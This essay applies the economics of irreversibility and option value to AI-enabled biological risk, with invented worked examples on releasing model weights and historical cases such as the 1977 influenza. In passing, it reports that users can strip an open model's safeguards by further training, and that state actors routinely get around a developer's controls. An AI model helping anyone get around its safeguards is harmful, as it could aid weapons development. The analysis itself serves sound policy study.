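# Irreversibility and the value of waiting in decisions about AI-enabled biological risk

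## Why it matters whether a decision can be taken back

AI-enabled biological risk is the added chance that people will cause a serious outbreak, deliberately or accidentally, because AI helped them. The help may come from a general chatbot that explains laboratory methods, or from a specialised model, trained on biological data, that proposes new proteins or viral genomes. The same abilities speed up work on vaccines and drugs, so a company or government that limits the danger usually gives up some benefit too. It also has to choose before anyone knows how large the danger is. Economists have a theory of choices like this, where a mistake may be permanent and better information is expected. Most of it began with the question of whether to build on wild land. Its central finding is that being able to decide later has value, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

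The central unknown in the biological case is uplift, meaning how much better people do a biological task with AI than with other resources alone, such as a search engine. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, of whom 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. It also reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disrupted five potential cases of users working in ways that could support such weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances dangerous viruses in order to study them. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are behind significant research with both peaceful and military uses and routinely get around its controls,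 not as a sign that Claude was about to enable an attack. None of this measures uplift, because the survey recorded beliefs, and five cases of uncertain intent are little evidence of how often misuse happens or how much the AI helped.

### The decisions at issue

The first decision is whether to publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it responds. Once the weights are published, anyone can download, keep and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. OpenAI faced this choice in 2025 with gpt-oss. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, to see what a hostile user could turn the model into. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company placed below its own "High" level of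 biological capability. OpenAI then published the weights of gpt-oss. A test like this has to come before release because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

A developer can also keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet. It then decides how much biological help the model should give, and to whom. Anthropic launched its most recent models with restrictions on biological queries that lend themselves to misuse. It can loosen or tighten those restrictions at any time, but the change affects only future conversations.

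Choosing what a model learns is a separate decision. Bettelheim and Owens relay a warning from researchers that training a model on data linking a virus's genetics to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters that keep weapons-relevant content out of training data, as well as methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from openly released models, with tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. Durable removal still needs research, which suggests that it is harder than leaving hazardous data out from the start.

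Lastly, a legislature can pass a law that compels any of the other choices. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that a small number of jurisdictions have begun to turn developers' risk-management practices into legal requirements. In the United States, there are growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards instead of relying on voluntary consultations between companies and officials.

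"Irreversible" can describe an act or an outcome. An irreversible act is one the decision-maker cannot take back, such as publishing a model's weights, and an irreversible outcome is one nobody can undo, such as deaths. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A company can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but this won't undo the deaths if the model has already helped someone start an epidemic. A developer can never recall weights it has published, even if they never hurt anyone.

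### What the ordinary comparison leaves out

Analysts usually judge a proposal by its expected net value. They list the possible outcomes, weight the net value of each by its probability, and compare acting now with never acting. The proposal passes if acting now has the higher expected value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, shows where this goes wrong. An owner can clear a forest for farming or leave it standing. She knows what the farm would earn, but she won't learn until after one period whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. In the chapter's figures, leaving the forest standing for both periods brings 320 if it does and 60 if it does not. Leaving it for one period and then clearing it brings 140. To complete the example, suppose that the two cases are equally likely and that clearing at once brings 200.

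| Choice | Forest proves valuable | Forest proves ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Never clear | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Wait, then choose | 320 | 140 | 230 |

The ordinary test compares only the top two rows and favours clearing, by 200 to 190. But the owner who waits averages 230, because she ends up keeping the forest only where it is worth keeping. If the forest proves ordinary, she gets 140 when she could have had 200, but waiting is still the best of the three options on average. This result does not depend on any dislike of risk, because the owner here cares only about averages. A taste for risk or an aversion to it would be a further consideration.

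The argument for waiting applies only when the act is irreversible, its effects are uncertain, and more information is coming.

If the owner could undo the clearing at no cost, she should clear the forest immediately and restore it if it turns out to be valuable. If 80 of the 200 from clearing at once arrives in the first period, when a standing forest would bring 20, this plan averages 290, well above what waiting brings. If clearing is permanent but she already knows the forest's value, she has no reason to wait, because she would clear an ordinary forest today and never clear a valuable one. If clearing is permanent and she is uncertain, but she learns nothing new by the second period, the averages stay the same. The best she can do after waiting is then to keep the forest, for 190, which is less than the 200 from clearing it at the start.

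The last case is the one that people most easily forget when they call for delay. As the OECD chapter puts it, if nothing can resolve the ignorance, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". A developer that cannot recall its weights, does not know how much they would help an attacker, and expects informative tests within the year meets all three conditions. If the tests will never come, or will be too weak to change its mind, it meets only two, and "let's wait until we know more" is no longer an argument. (There may be other arguments for holding back. An expected net value below zero is a perfectly good one.)

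Real cases are also less clear-cut than the forest in the table. According to the chapter, irreversibility comes in degrees. For example, a secondary forest may grow back on cleared land and look much like the old one but have a different ecology.

### Where the idea came from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. They considered whether to preserve or develop a wild area when development is permanent and the future benefits of either choice are uncertain. The standard practice was to replace the uncertain benefits with their expected value and then compare the two options. Arrow and Fisher showed that this undervalues preservation because it ignores the chance to choose again with better information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option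 Value in Environmental Economics*, later wrote that the practice may seem irrational but had been used by "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

Claude Henry, working separately, published a parallel result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty: The Irreversibility Effect*. "Irreversibility effect" became the name for the general claim that the prospect of learning favours whichever choice keeps more options open. Arrow and Fisher called the missing value quasi-option value. They added "quasi" to distinguish it from an older "option value", which concerned people's aversion to risk and could be negative. Quasi-option value is never negative, because a decision-maker is always free to ignore new information.

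Fifteen years later, *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) settled what the new quantity measured. It is the value of information to a decision-maker who has not yet taken the irreversible step, as distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the forest example it is 40, the difference between 230 for an owner who waits and learns and 190 for one who waits and learns nothing. The same information is worth nothing to an owner who has already cleared the land. Hanemann also found that some of his conclusions need changing when development can come in any amount rather than all or nothing. This matters for AI because developers can often widen access in steps.

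Economists who studied business investment had arrived at a similar idea. Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it while they wait for news about prices and costs. A firm that can build a factory now or next year holds something like a financial option, a right to buy that it need not use. Building the factory uses up the option, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty* that the firm should count the lost option's value as part of the factory's cost.

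The environmental and investment versions are not formally equivalent, although Fisher believed they were. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the difference. Quasi-option value is what learning adds once the decision-maker has postponed. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the decision-maker's total gain from being able to choose later, with more information, instead of having to choose between now and never. For the forest owner, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 30, because waiting brings 230 and the better of the other two choices brings 200. Someone who confuses it with the quasi-option value of 40 can count the same benefit twice. The formulas belong with the calculation of the value of holding back.

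The value of waiting matters much more in some decisions than in others. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than correctly estimating ordinary values, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. In another study, a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value respondents placed on being able to learn for a year before committing was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result transfers to biology, but the Costa Rican study is a useful warning against refining estimates of option value at the expense of estimating the harm.

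Sunstein (2006) brought the argument from economics into law in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should "purchase an 'option' to prevent the harm at a later ...". He called this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. The losses from taking the precaution in the meantime can be too large to justify the option. Sunstein proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, based partly on people's failure to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe can be, even when its probability is low. A pandemic could fall under both principles, but evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

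### Two opposite uses of one argument

In the debate over AI and biology, the best-known use of the argument is against publishing model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states that "weight releases are irreversible." Users can train an open model further on virology papers and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. If the model had expert-level skill in virology, release could put catastrophic weapons within reach of people without expertise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also starts from the fact that nobody can recall released models, and proposes to make openness depend on rigorous risk assessment. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control on publication. Few people dispute that a release is irreversible, but the harm that would follow from it is still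 a matter of probability.

Opponents of early regulation draw on the same theory. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, treats the power to legislate as an option that regulators can hold until they understand the problem. This argument for flexibility becomes one about irreversibility if we add that laws tend to outlive the reasons for them, or that the research they prevent and the patients who miss a treatment are lost for good. Sunstein had allowed for this, writing that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem and that regulation itself may cause them.

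Bullock (2026) describes the two camps as "permissionless innovation", which would limit government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards, and a precautionary approach that holds frontier models back until their developers prove them safe. Both can appeal to the value of waiting, but the precautionary camp would wait to release the model, while the permissionless camp would wait to pass new laws. Climate policy has faced the same difficulty. According to the OECD chapter, money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up while governments study the question can't be reversed either.

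So pointing out that a step is irreversible doesn't settle whether to take it, because the other side can usually make the same point about the alternative. Decision-makers need to know how much of each loss would be permanent, how likely it is, and whether information that would distinguish the two cases will arrive in time to affect the decision.

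## Calculating the value of holding back

The forest owner's two figures, 40 and 30, came from subtracting one average from another. The same subtraction works for an AI model's weights if we pick the right averages. Traeger sets out those averages in a two-period model, later published in the journal article *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014).

### The two-period model

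A decision-maker chooses in the first period whether to act (x₁ = 1) or hold back (x₁ = 0). If she holds back, she chooses again in the second period (x₂ = 1 or 0). Acting is irreversible only in the sense that x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, which leaves her no second choice.

Her payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ stands for whatever she doesn't yet know, such as whether a model would help someone start an epidemic. E[...] is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

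Acting now is worth V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], whatever she learns later, because she has nothing left to decide. The worth of holding back depends on what she will be able to do afterwards:

- If she will learn θ and then choose, it is Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)].
- If she can act later but will learn nothing, it is Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)].
- If she can never act, it is Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

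Here "max" means she picks the x₂ with the higher figure, and the superscripts l, p and n stand for learning, postponement and never. The formulas for Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0) differ only in the order of "max" and "E". With learning, she picks the better x₂ for each θ, and E then averages the results. Without learning, she must pick one x₂ for all values of θ. The average of the best results can't be lower than the best average result, so Vˡ(0) is never below Vᵖ(0). Vᵖ(0) is never below Vⁿ(0) either, because if she can act later, she can also choose not to.

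Each of the quantities in this literature is a difference between two of these values:

- Expected net value, Traeger's NPV, is V(1) − Vⁿ(0).
- Quasi-option value, or QOV, is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the gain from learning once she has held back.
- Simple option value, or SOV, is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0). It is the gain from being able to act later rather than never, even if she learns nothing.
- The Dixit–Pindyck option value, or DPOV, is max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}. The second maximum leaves her only now or never.

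She should act now if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns the left side into the expected net value and the right side into QOV + SOV. The rule is therefore to act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

The ordinary rule is to accept a project if its net present value (NPV) is above zero. The corrected rule also includes simple option value, because someone who turns a project down today can still accept it later and loses only the value given up by waiting.

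The Dixit–Pindyck value leads to the same decision through a different calculation. If it is positive, she should wait. If it is zero, she should follow the ordinary rule, which is to act now if NPV is positive and never if NPV is negative.

### The release example

The numbers in this example are pure invention. A company lets people use its new model over the internet and is deciding whether to publish the weights as well, which it could never undo. All figures are in billions of dollars, they cover everyone affected, and zero stands for keeping the weights private for good. Open release would bring 4 in the first year and 12 in the years after that. With probability 0.1 the model is dangerous, and release would then cost 100 in the later years, because somebody would use it to cause an outbreak. At the end of the first year the company will find out for certain which kind of model it has,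 whether or not it has released it. (Real tests are less conclusive, which makes waiting worth less.)

| Plan | Safe (probability 0.9) | Dangerous (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, V(1) | 16 | −84 | 6 |
| Wait, learn, then choose, Vˡ(0) | 12 | 0 | 10.8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release, Vᵖ(0) | 12 | −88 | 2 |
| Never release, Vⁿ(0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, the company compares 6 with 0 and chooses release. But quasi-option value is 10.8 − 2 = 8.8 and simple option value is 2 − 0 = 2. Their sum is 10.8, which is more than 6, so the company should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 10.8 − 6 = 4.8, the amount by which waiting leaves everyone better off on average.

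A quicker way to calculate the 4.8 is to subtract the benefit that waiting gives up from the expected loss it avoids. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit of 4 for certain. It removes a one-in-ten chance of releasing a dangerous model in the later years, which would cause a net loss of 88 (100 of harm less 12 of benefit). A tenth of 88 is 8.8, and subtracting 4 leaves 4.8.

The example leaves out discounting, but including it would change little. If the company values a dollar in the later years at β dollars today, waiting is better whenever β is above about 0.45. Discounting matters more in an example from Traeger, where an investment costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Postponing the investment delays the whole return, so waiting is better only if β is above two thirds.

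Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, made the same comparison with partly realistic figures. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain region of Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to create a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit. They estimated that developing the land had higher expected future benefits than preserving it, $3.111 billion compared with $0.763 billion. Even so, they valued being able to learn before deciding at $0.328 billion. The land should therefore be developed immediately only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. The corresponding figures in the release example are 4 for the immediate benefit and 8.8 for the value of learning.

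The answer depends heavily on how likely the danger is. This table keeps everything else in the example fixed:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | NPV | QOV | SOV | DPOV | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 1.76 | 10 | 0 | Release now |
| 5% | 11 | 4.4 | 7 | 0.4 | Wait |
| 10% | 6 | 8.8 | 2 | 4.8 | Wait |
| 20% | −4 | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 | Wait |
| 50% | −34 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Wait |

The ordinary rule favours release until the chance of danger reaches 16%, but the corrected rule stops favouring immediate release at about 4.5%. Between those two figures, an analyst who ignores learning will release a model that she should have held for a year. Above 16%, neither rule favours immediate release, but the ordinary rule makes the refusal final, which rules out publishing the model later if it turns out to be safe.

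### How two option values came to look like one

Even economists have mixed up these quantities. When Fisher tried to prove the environmental and investment versions equivalent, he wrote the Dixit–Pindyck value as one maximum minus another, much as above, but he changed the second. Dixit and Pindyck assumed the investor must invest now or never, whereas Fisher let the investor invest later without new information. He then cancelled the terms that the two maxima appeared to share, which left the formula for quasi-option value.

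The cancellation works only if waiting is the better choice in both maxima. In the release example, Fisher's second maximum is 6, the larger of 6 (release now) and 2 (wait and learn nothing), but his cancellation treats it as 2. His formula therefore gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 8.8 instead of the correct 4.8.

In a 2003 note, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate pointed out the flaw. A journal published the note in 2005. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "postponement value" that does not depend on learning. In Traeger's notation, the postponement value is Vᵖ(0) − V(1). For the release example it is 2 − 6 = −4, the negative of the first year's benefit. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 8.8 gives the correct 4.8. Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and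 Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

He was right in some cases, though. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) observed that Mensink and Requate had considered only projects that an uninformed decision-maker would start immediately. The two values are equal if she would instead hold back and would never act later without new information, as in the 20% and 50% rows of the table.

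In Dixit and Pindyck's textbook example, using quasi-option value alone would lead an investor to build too early. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, but next year the price will move permanently to 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* calculates that building now is worth 600, committing today to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price is worth 773. Quasi-option value is about 227 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 173. An investor who compared 600 with 227 would build at once and lose the 173. She should first add the simple option value of 545 to the 227.

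Even the OECD chapter is an unreliable guide to the terms. It defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving for ever, whichever is higher. When waiting is the best plan, this equals the Dixit–Pindyck value. In the release example, the OECD formula gives a quasi-option value of 4.8, while Traeger's gives 8.8. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so a published figure for "option value" means little until we know what the author subtracted from what.

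Hanemann's reading of quasi-option value as a conditional value of information gives the gap between 8.8 and 4.8 a practical meaning. Suppose a laboratory offers to determine by the end of the year whether the model is dangerous, and nobody will find out otherwise. If a law already requires the company to keep the weights private until then, the answer is worth 8.8, because it raises the value of the company's position from 2 to 10.8. If the company is free to publish today, the answer is worth only 4.8, because without it the company would publish and get 6. Fisher and Hanemann show that the conditional value (here 8.8) is always at least as large as the unconditional one (here 4.8).

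*Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* disputes this because the Dixit–Pindyck value sometimes exceeds quasi-option value, for instance when a project would lose money now but is likely to make money next year. But the objection depends on equating Hanemann's unconditional value of information with the Dixit–Pindyck value. Fisher and Hanemann's definition allows the uninformed decision-maker to act later, and their result holds under that definition.

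### Mistakes in using the figures

We calculate quasi-option value from the same payoffs and probabilities as everything else, and it can be small. At a 2% chance of danger, it is 1.76, and the company should publish today whether or not publication is permanent. People often treat quasi-option value as a general bonus for caution. *Metis AI* (2026), which lists irreversibility among five features that set certain tasks apart, concludes from Dixit and Pindyck that irreversible commitments require "a substantially elevated threshold for action". It says this threshold reflects what the commitment forfeits and not the expected outcome, but what a commitment forfeits is itself an expected outcome.

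Quasi-option value also doesn't always grow with the danger, as a bonus for caution should. In the release example, it rises until the chance that the model is dangerous reaches 12%, then falls. At 12%, a company that had waited and learned nothing would see publishing and not publishing as equally good, so information helps it most. At 50%, it would keep the weights private anyway, and a test could change that decision only by showing that the model is safe. If the company were certain that the model was dangerous, quasi-option value would be zero, even though the company should never publish.

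The economist A. Myrick Freeman made the opposite mistake in 1984 by denying that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, Vˡ(0) − V(1), which can be negative. In the 2% row, quasi-option value is 1.76, while the net benefit of waiting is 11.76 − 14 = −2.24. A company that waited would gain something from learning, but not enough to make waiting the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed the net benefit must be positive. In Arrow and Fisher's paper, irreversibility reduces the benefits of development, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

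The 1985 note also describes a case where adding quasi-option value to one side is correct. An official might know that she can postpone a decision but forget that she will learn something in the meantime. She would then compare 6 for release with 2 for waiting, and release. A tax on release equal to the quasi-option value, 8.8, would lower her 6 to −2.8 and lead her to wait. An official who already values waiting at 10.8 has allowed for learning, so adding 8.8 would count it twice. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it. Freeman and his co-authors later wrote, in a passage quoted in the OECD chapter, that someone who already uses the best sequential strategy has no reason to calculate it at all.

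Some analysts nevertheless count quasi-option value as an additional benefit. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) adds it to existence value, the amount people would pay simply for something to exist. According to the OECD chapter, this kind of addition is incorrect because quasi-option value measures the gain from deciding better, not something people value in the resource itself.

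Adding quasi-option value to the Dixit–Pindyck value is also a mistake. In the release example, it would give 8.8 + 4.8 = 13.6, and the error would matter once waiting caused losses that the example leaves out. For instance, vaccine researchers may lack a tool for a year, or another developer may release a similar model in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the timing of pauses for safety research, counts the hazard that people face during the pause. Waiting is worthwhile only if such losses total no more than 4.8. Suppose they come to 7. Waiting is then worth 10.8 − 7 = 3.8, less than the 6 from releasing now, but an analyst who took either 8.8 or 13.6 as the gain from waiting would still hold the model back.

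Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with risk aversion, partly because the older concept of "option value" did concern risk aversion. The 8.8 in the release example involves no dislike of risk. Suppose instead that nobody will learn anything, but society dreads an epidemic so much that it counts the loss of 100 as 200. Release now is then worth 4 + 12 − 20 = −4, and the company should never publish. The decision rests on dread alone, and quasi-option value is zero. When both considerations are present, the analyst should include the dread in the payoffs and run the calculation once. If she then raises the resulting quasi-option value to be careful, she counts the dread twice.

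The last mistake is to claim quasi-option value when no possible finding would change the decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites a warning from the management literature that a sequence of decisions is an option only if, among other conditions, the later decision is a meaningful one. Suppose that a dangerous model would cause harm of 10 after release instead of 100. Its later benefits of 12 would still exceed the harm, so the company would publish at the end of the year whatever the tests showed. Waiting is then worth 11 with or without the tests, so quasi-option value is zero, and releasing now is worth 15. Similarly, a regulator that would keep a restriction in place even after reassuring results can't justify it by what it might learn.

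According to CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the decision to release an open-weight model rests solely with its developer. Suppose the developer receives all the benefits in the original example but would bear only 10 of the 100 in harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It would then publish a dangerous model as readily as a safe one. The tests that are worth 8.8 to society once the model is on hold would be worth nothing to the developer, so it would have no financial reason to pay for them or wait for the results.

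## Judging which biological harms can be undone

In the release example, the harm from a dangerous model was 100, and nobody could reduce it once the weights were public. In a real decision, some of the harm might stop if the developer withdrew the model, some might fade after a few years, and some would never go away. An analyst has to sort these harms before putting figures on them, because this can change the answer.

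### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. By this standard, publishing a model and keeping it private for a week are both irreversible, so calling them irreversible doesn't help anyone choose between them.

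Sunstein (2010, *Irreversibility*) thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean one of two things. The first is a loss of flexibility, where acting now removes a choice they would like to make later with better information. The second is the loss of something unique, such as a species, that money can't really replace. Unique things still don't have infinite value. People limit what they will spend to see their friends, for example, though they would think it odd to treat a friend as equivalent to a sum of money. Sunstein applies both ideas to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics.

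Only the loss of flexibility creates option value. Suppose the loss of 100 in the release example were entirely financial, because the outbreak would kill farm animals and the government could compensate the farmers in full. Quasi-option value would still be 8.8, since publishing the weights would be just as permanent. If the 100 stood for human lives instead, quasi-option value would be no higher, and it would still be zero if waiting taught us nothing. The uniqueness of what is lost is therefore part of the payoffs, not a separate source of option value.

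Permanence alone is also a poor guide to how much a harm matters. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody proposes special precautions against it. Because irreversibility comes in degrees, he suggests asking what it would cost to reverse a harm. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that a remedy, such as compensation for a bereaved family, may not be enough, or outsiders may never know whether it is.

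### Separating the act from the outcome

An analyst can sort a possible harm by answering four questions:

1. What exactly would the decision-maker do, and what harm might follow from it?
2. Could she stop doing it, how soon, and who could still cause the harm after she stopped?
3. Would harm that had already begun continue or grow without her?
4. How long would each part of that harm last, and what would it cost to repair?

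Acts and outcomes can each be reversible or irreversible, which gives four combinations:

| | People can repair the outcome | Nobody can repair the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision-maker can take back the act** | A hosted model gives a vaccine laboratory bad advice. The company corrects the model and the laboratory repeats the work. | A hosted model helps someone start an epidemic. The company switches it off, but people have already died. |
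| **The decision-maker cannot take back the act** | A journal publishes a weakness in an existing vaccine. Manufacturers fix the vaccine before anyone exploits the finding. | A developer publishes a model's weights, and someone uses the model to start a pandemic. |

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes a close historical parallel to the top right-hand case. In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California received a licence to make the new polio vaccine, and some of its batches contained live virus. Roughly 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days. The quick withdrawal on 27 April worked, and new cases fell sharply by June. But the virus had already spread from vaccinated children to their families, and the withdrawal did nothing for the 164 people the incident left severely paralysed or the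 10 it killed.

This kind of delay can change the decision in the release example. Suppose the company, instead of publishing the weights, can open its hosted model to everyone for the same benefits, and will withdraw it after a year if it proves dangerous. Opening access now brings 4 in the first year and a 90% chance of 12 later, or 14.8 on average before counting any harm. Waiting brings 10.8, so the company should open access now if withdrawal prevents all the harm. Let R be the harm from a dangerous model that withdrawal would not prevent. Opening access now is worth 14.8 − 0.1R, so waiting is better whenever R is above 40.

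A company that can switch off its model may therefore still have a reason to wait. If an outbreak begins during the first year, nobody can later choose to prevent it. This reasoning assumes, as the example does, that the company can discover the danger without opening access.

R also depends on when the company would actually withdraw the model, which may be later than when it could. Sunstein discusses an opinion by the judge Stephen Breyer about government projects that go ahead without a proper environmental assessment. Breyer suspected that officials have an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". A company might be similarly reluctant to withdraw a model that thousands of laboratories relied on.

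### Taking back published models and findings

No developer can recall an open-weight model, but a government may be able to make it harder to get. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, most users would need to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and a US ban could reach all of these. A ban would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary companies as anything else on the dark web. The article concedes that US law cannot easily reach facilities and customers abroad, and proposes international cooperation, particularly with China.

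In the release example, a ban that began after a year would take away the later benefits of a dangerous model, so the threshold of 40 applies here too. The ban would have to prevent at least 60 of the 100 in harm for immediate publication to be as good as waiting. This seems unlikely, because people planning an attack are the least likely to obey a ban and could have saved a copy of the model before it started.

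Precautions for open-weight models therefore have to work mostly before publication. Two of the most important, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, are choosing the training data carefully, which reduces the risk, and giving auditors full access to the model, which lets them measure it. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that restrictions should depend on how irreversible a step is and how much risk has been demonstrated. Under this principle, a developer could face a stricter test for publishing weights than for offering the same model over the internet. That fits the arithmetic above, provided the developer can detect misuse of the hosted model and stop it early.

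Published findings are even harder to take back than model weights. Weights are large files, and running a capable model takes suitable computers, which gives a government something to control. But a dangerous finding may fit in a paragraph. If a journal retracts the article, people who have read and understood it will still know the finding, and other scientists may be able to reach the same result independently.

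Withdrawing a hosted model also achieves less as time passes, because open-weight models catch up with it. Most estimates of this lag are between four and ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model in June, performed about as well as a closed model from the previous December.

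Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The subject also matters. For hacking skills, UK AISI measured a gap of four to five months, down from six to ten in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported six to seven months in October 2026. None of these figures is specific to biology, where the gap could be shorter or longer.

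If the gap in biology is similar, a company that withdraws a dangerous ability from its hosted model gains perhaps half a year before an attacker can download something comparable. It may gain more if other developers keep hazardous material out of their training data. The analyst should include in R any harm that would follow anyway from those later models, because the withdrawal won't prevent it. (The same harm would also follow if the company had never opened access, so it must appear in the figure for waiting too.)

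### How permanent a pandemic is

The 1977 influenza epidemic is the best evidence of how long the effects of one virus release can last. It began in north-eastern China in May, soon appeared in the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. The virus belonged to the H1N1 subtype, which had disappeared from humans in 1957. According to *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, the disease was generally mild and almost entirely confined to people under 25, a pattern researchers attributed to H1N1's twenty-year absence.

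The 1977 virus was also very similar to strains from around 1950. If it had been passing between people since then, it should have changed a great deal, and influenza viruses have no known dormant phase. The obvious remaining explanation is that somebody had stored it. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* considers a laboratory accident, an escape from a vaccine trial and a deliberate release as a weapon. It concludes that a natural origin is unlikely but that there isn't enough evidence to determine which of the three happened. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* also describes the laboratory theories as unconfirmed.

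Dhawan and colleagues are more confident and treat the case as an accidental release. In 1976, an influenza outbreak at Fort Dix, a US Army base, led the United States to start a vaccination programme. The researchers think it plausible that a Chinese or Soviet vaccine facility then revived an old strain. Many samples from 1977, though not all, had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains, which supports this account.

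The virus's origin matters a great deal when deciding which kinds of research to restrict, but much less when judging whether the harm can be undone, because the virus would have been just as hard to recall after an accident, a trial or an attack.

H1N1 viruses of this kind circulated until 2009, according to *Antigenic and structural analysis of the influenza hemagglutinin lateral patch*. They died out after 32 years because a new pandemic virus replaced them. Few people would choose that as a remedy. *ICU admission and mortality in adult patients with influenza A(H1N1)pdm09-related pneumonia* cites an estimate of 123,000 to 203,000 deaths from the 2009 pandemic. The new virus then became seasonal and still causes illness and death despite effective vaccines. Extinction may not be permanent either, since scientists have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus from the remains of its victims,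 as *Clinical evidence that the pandemic from 1889 to 1891* recounts.

In a cost-benefit analysis, a harm that ends after 32 years can carry most of the loss of a permanent one. Suppose that a circulating virus causes losses of 1 unit a year and the interest rate is 4%. The present value of the loss is 25 units if the virus never disappears and 17.9 units, more than 70% as much, if it disappears after 32 years. Treating the virus as a minor problem because it is temporary would therefore badly understate the harm.

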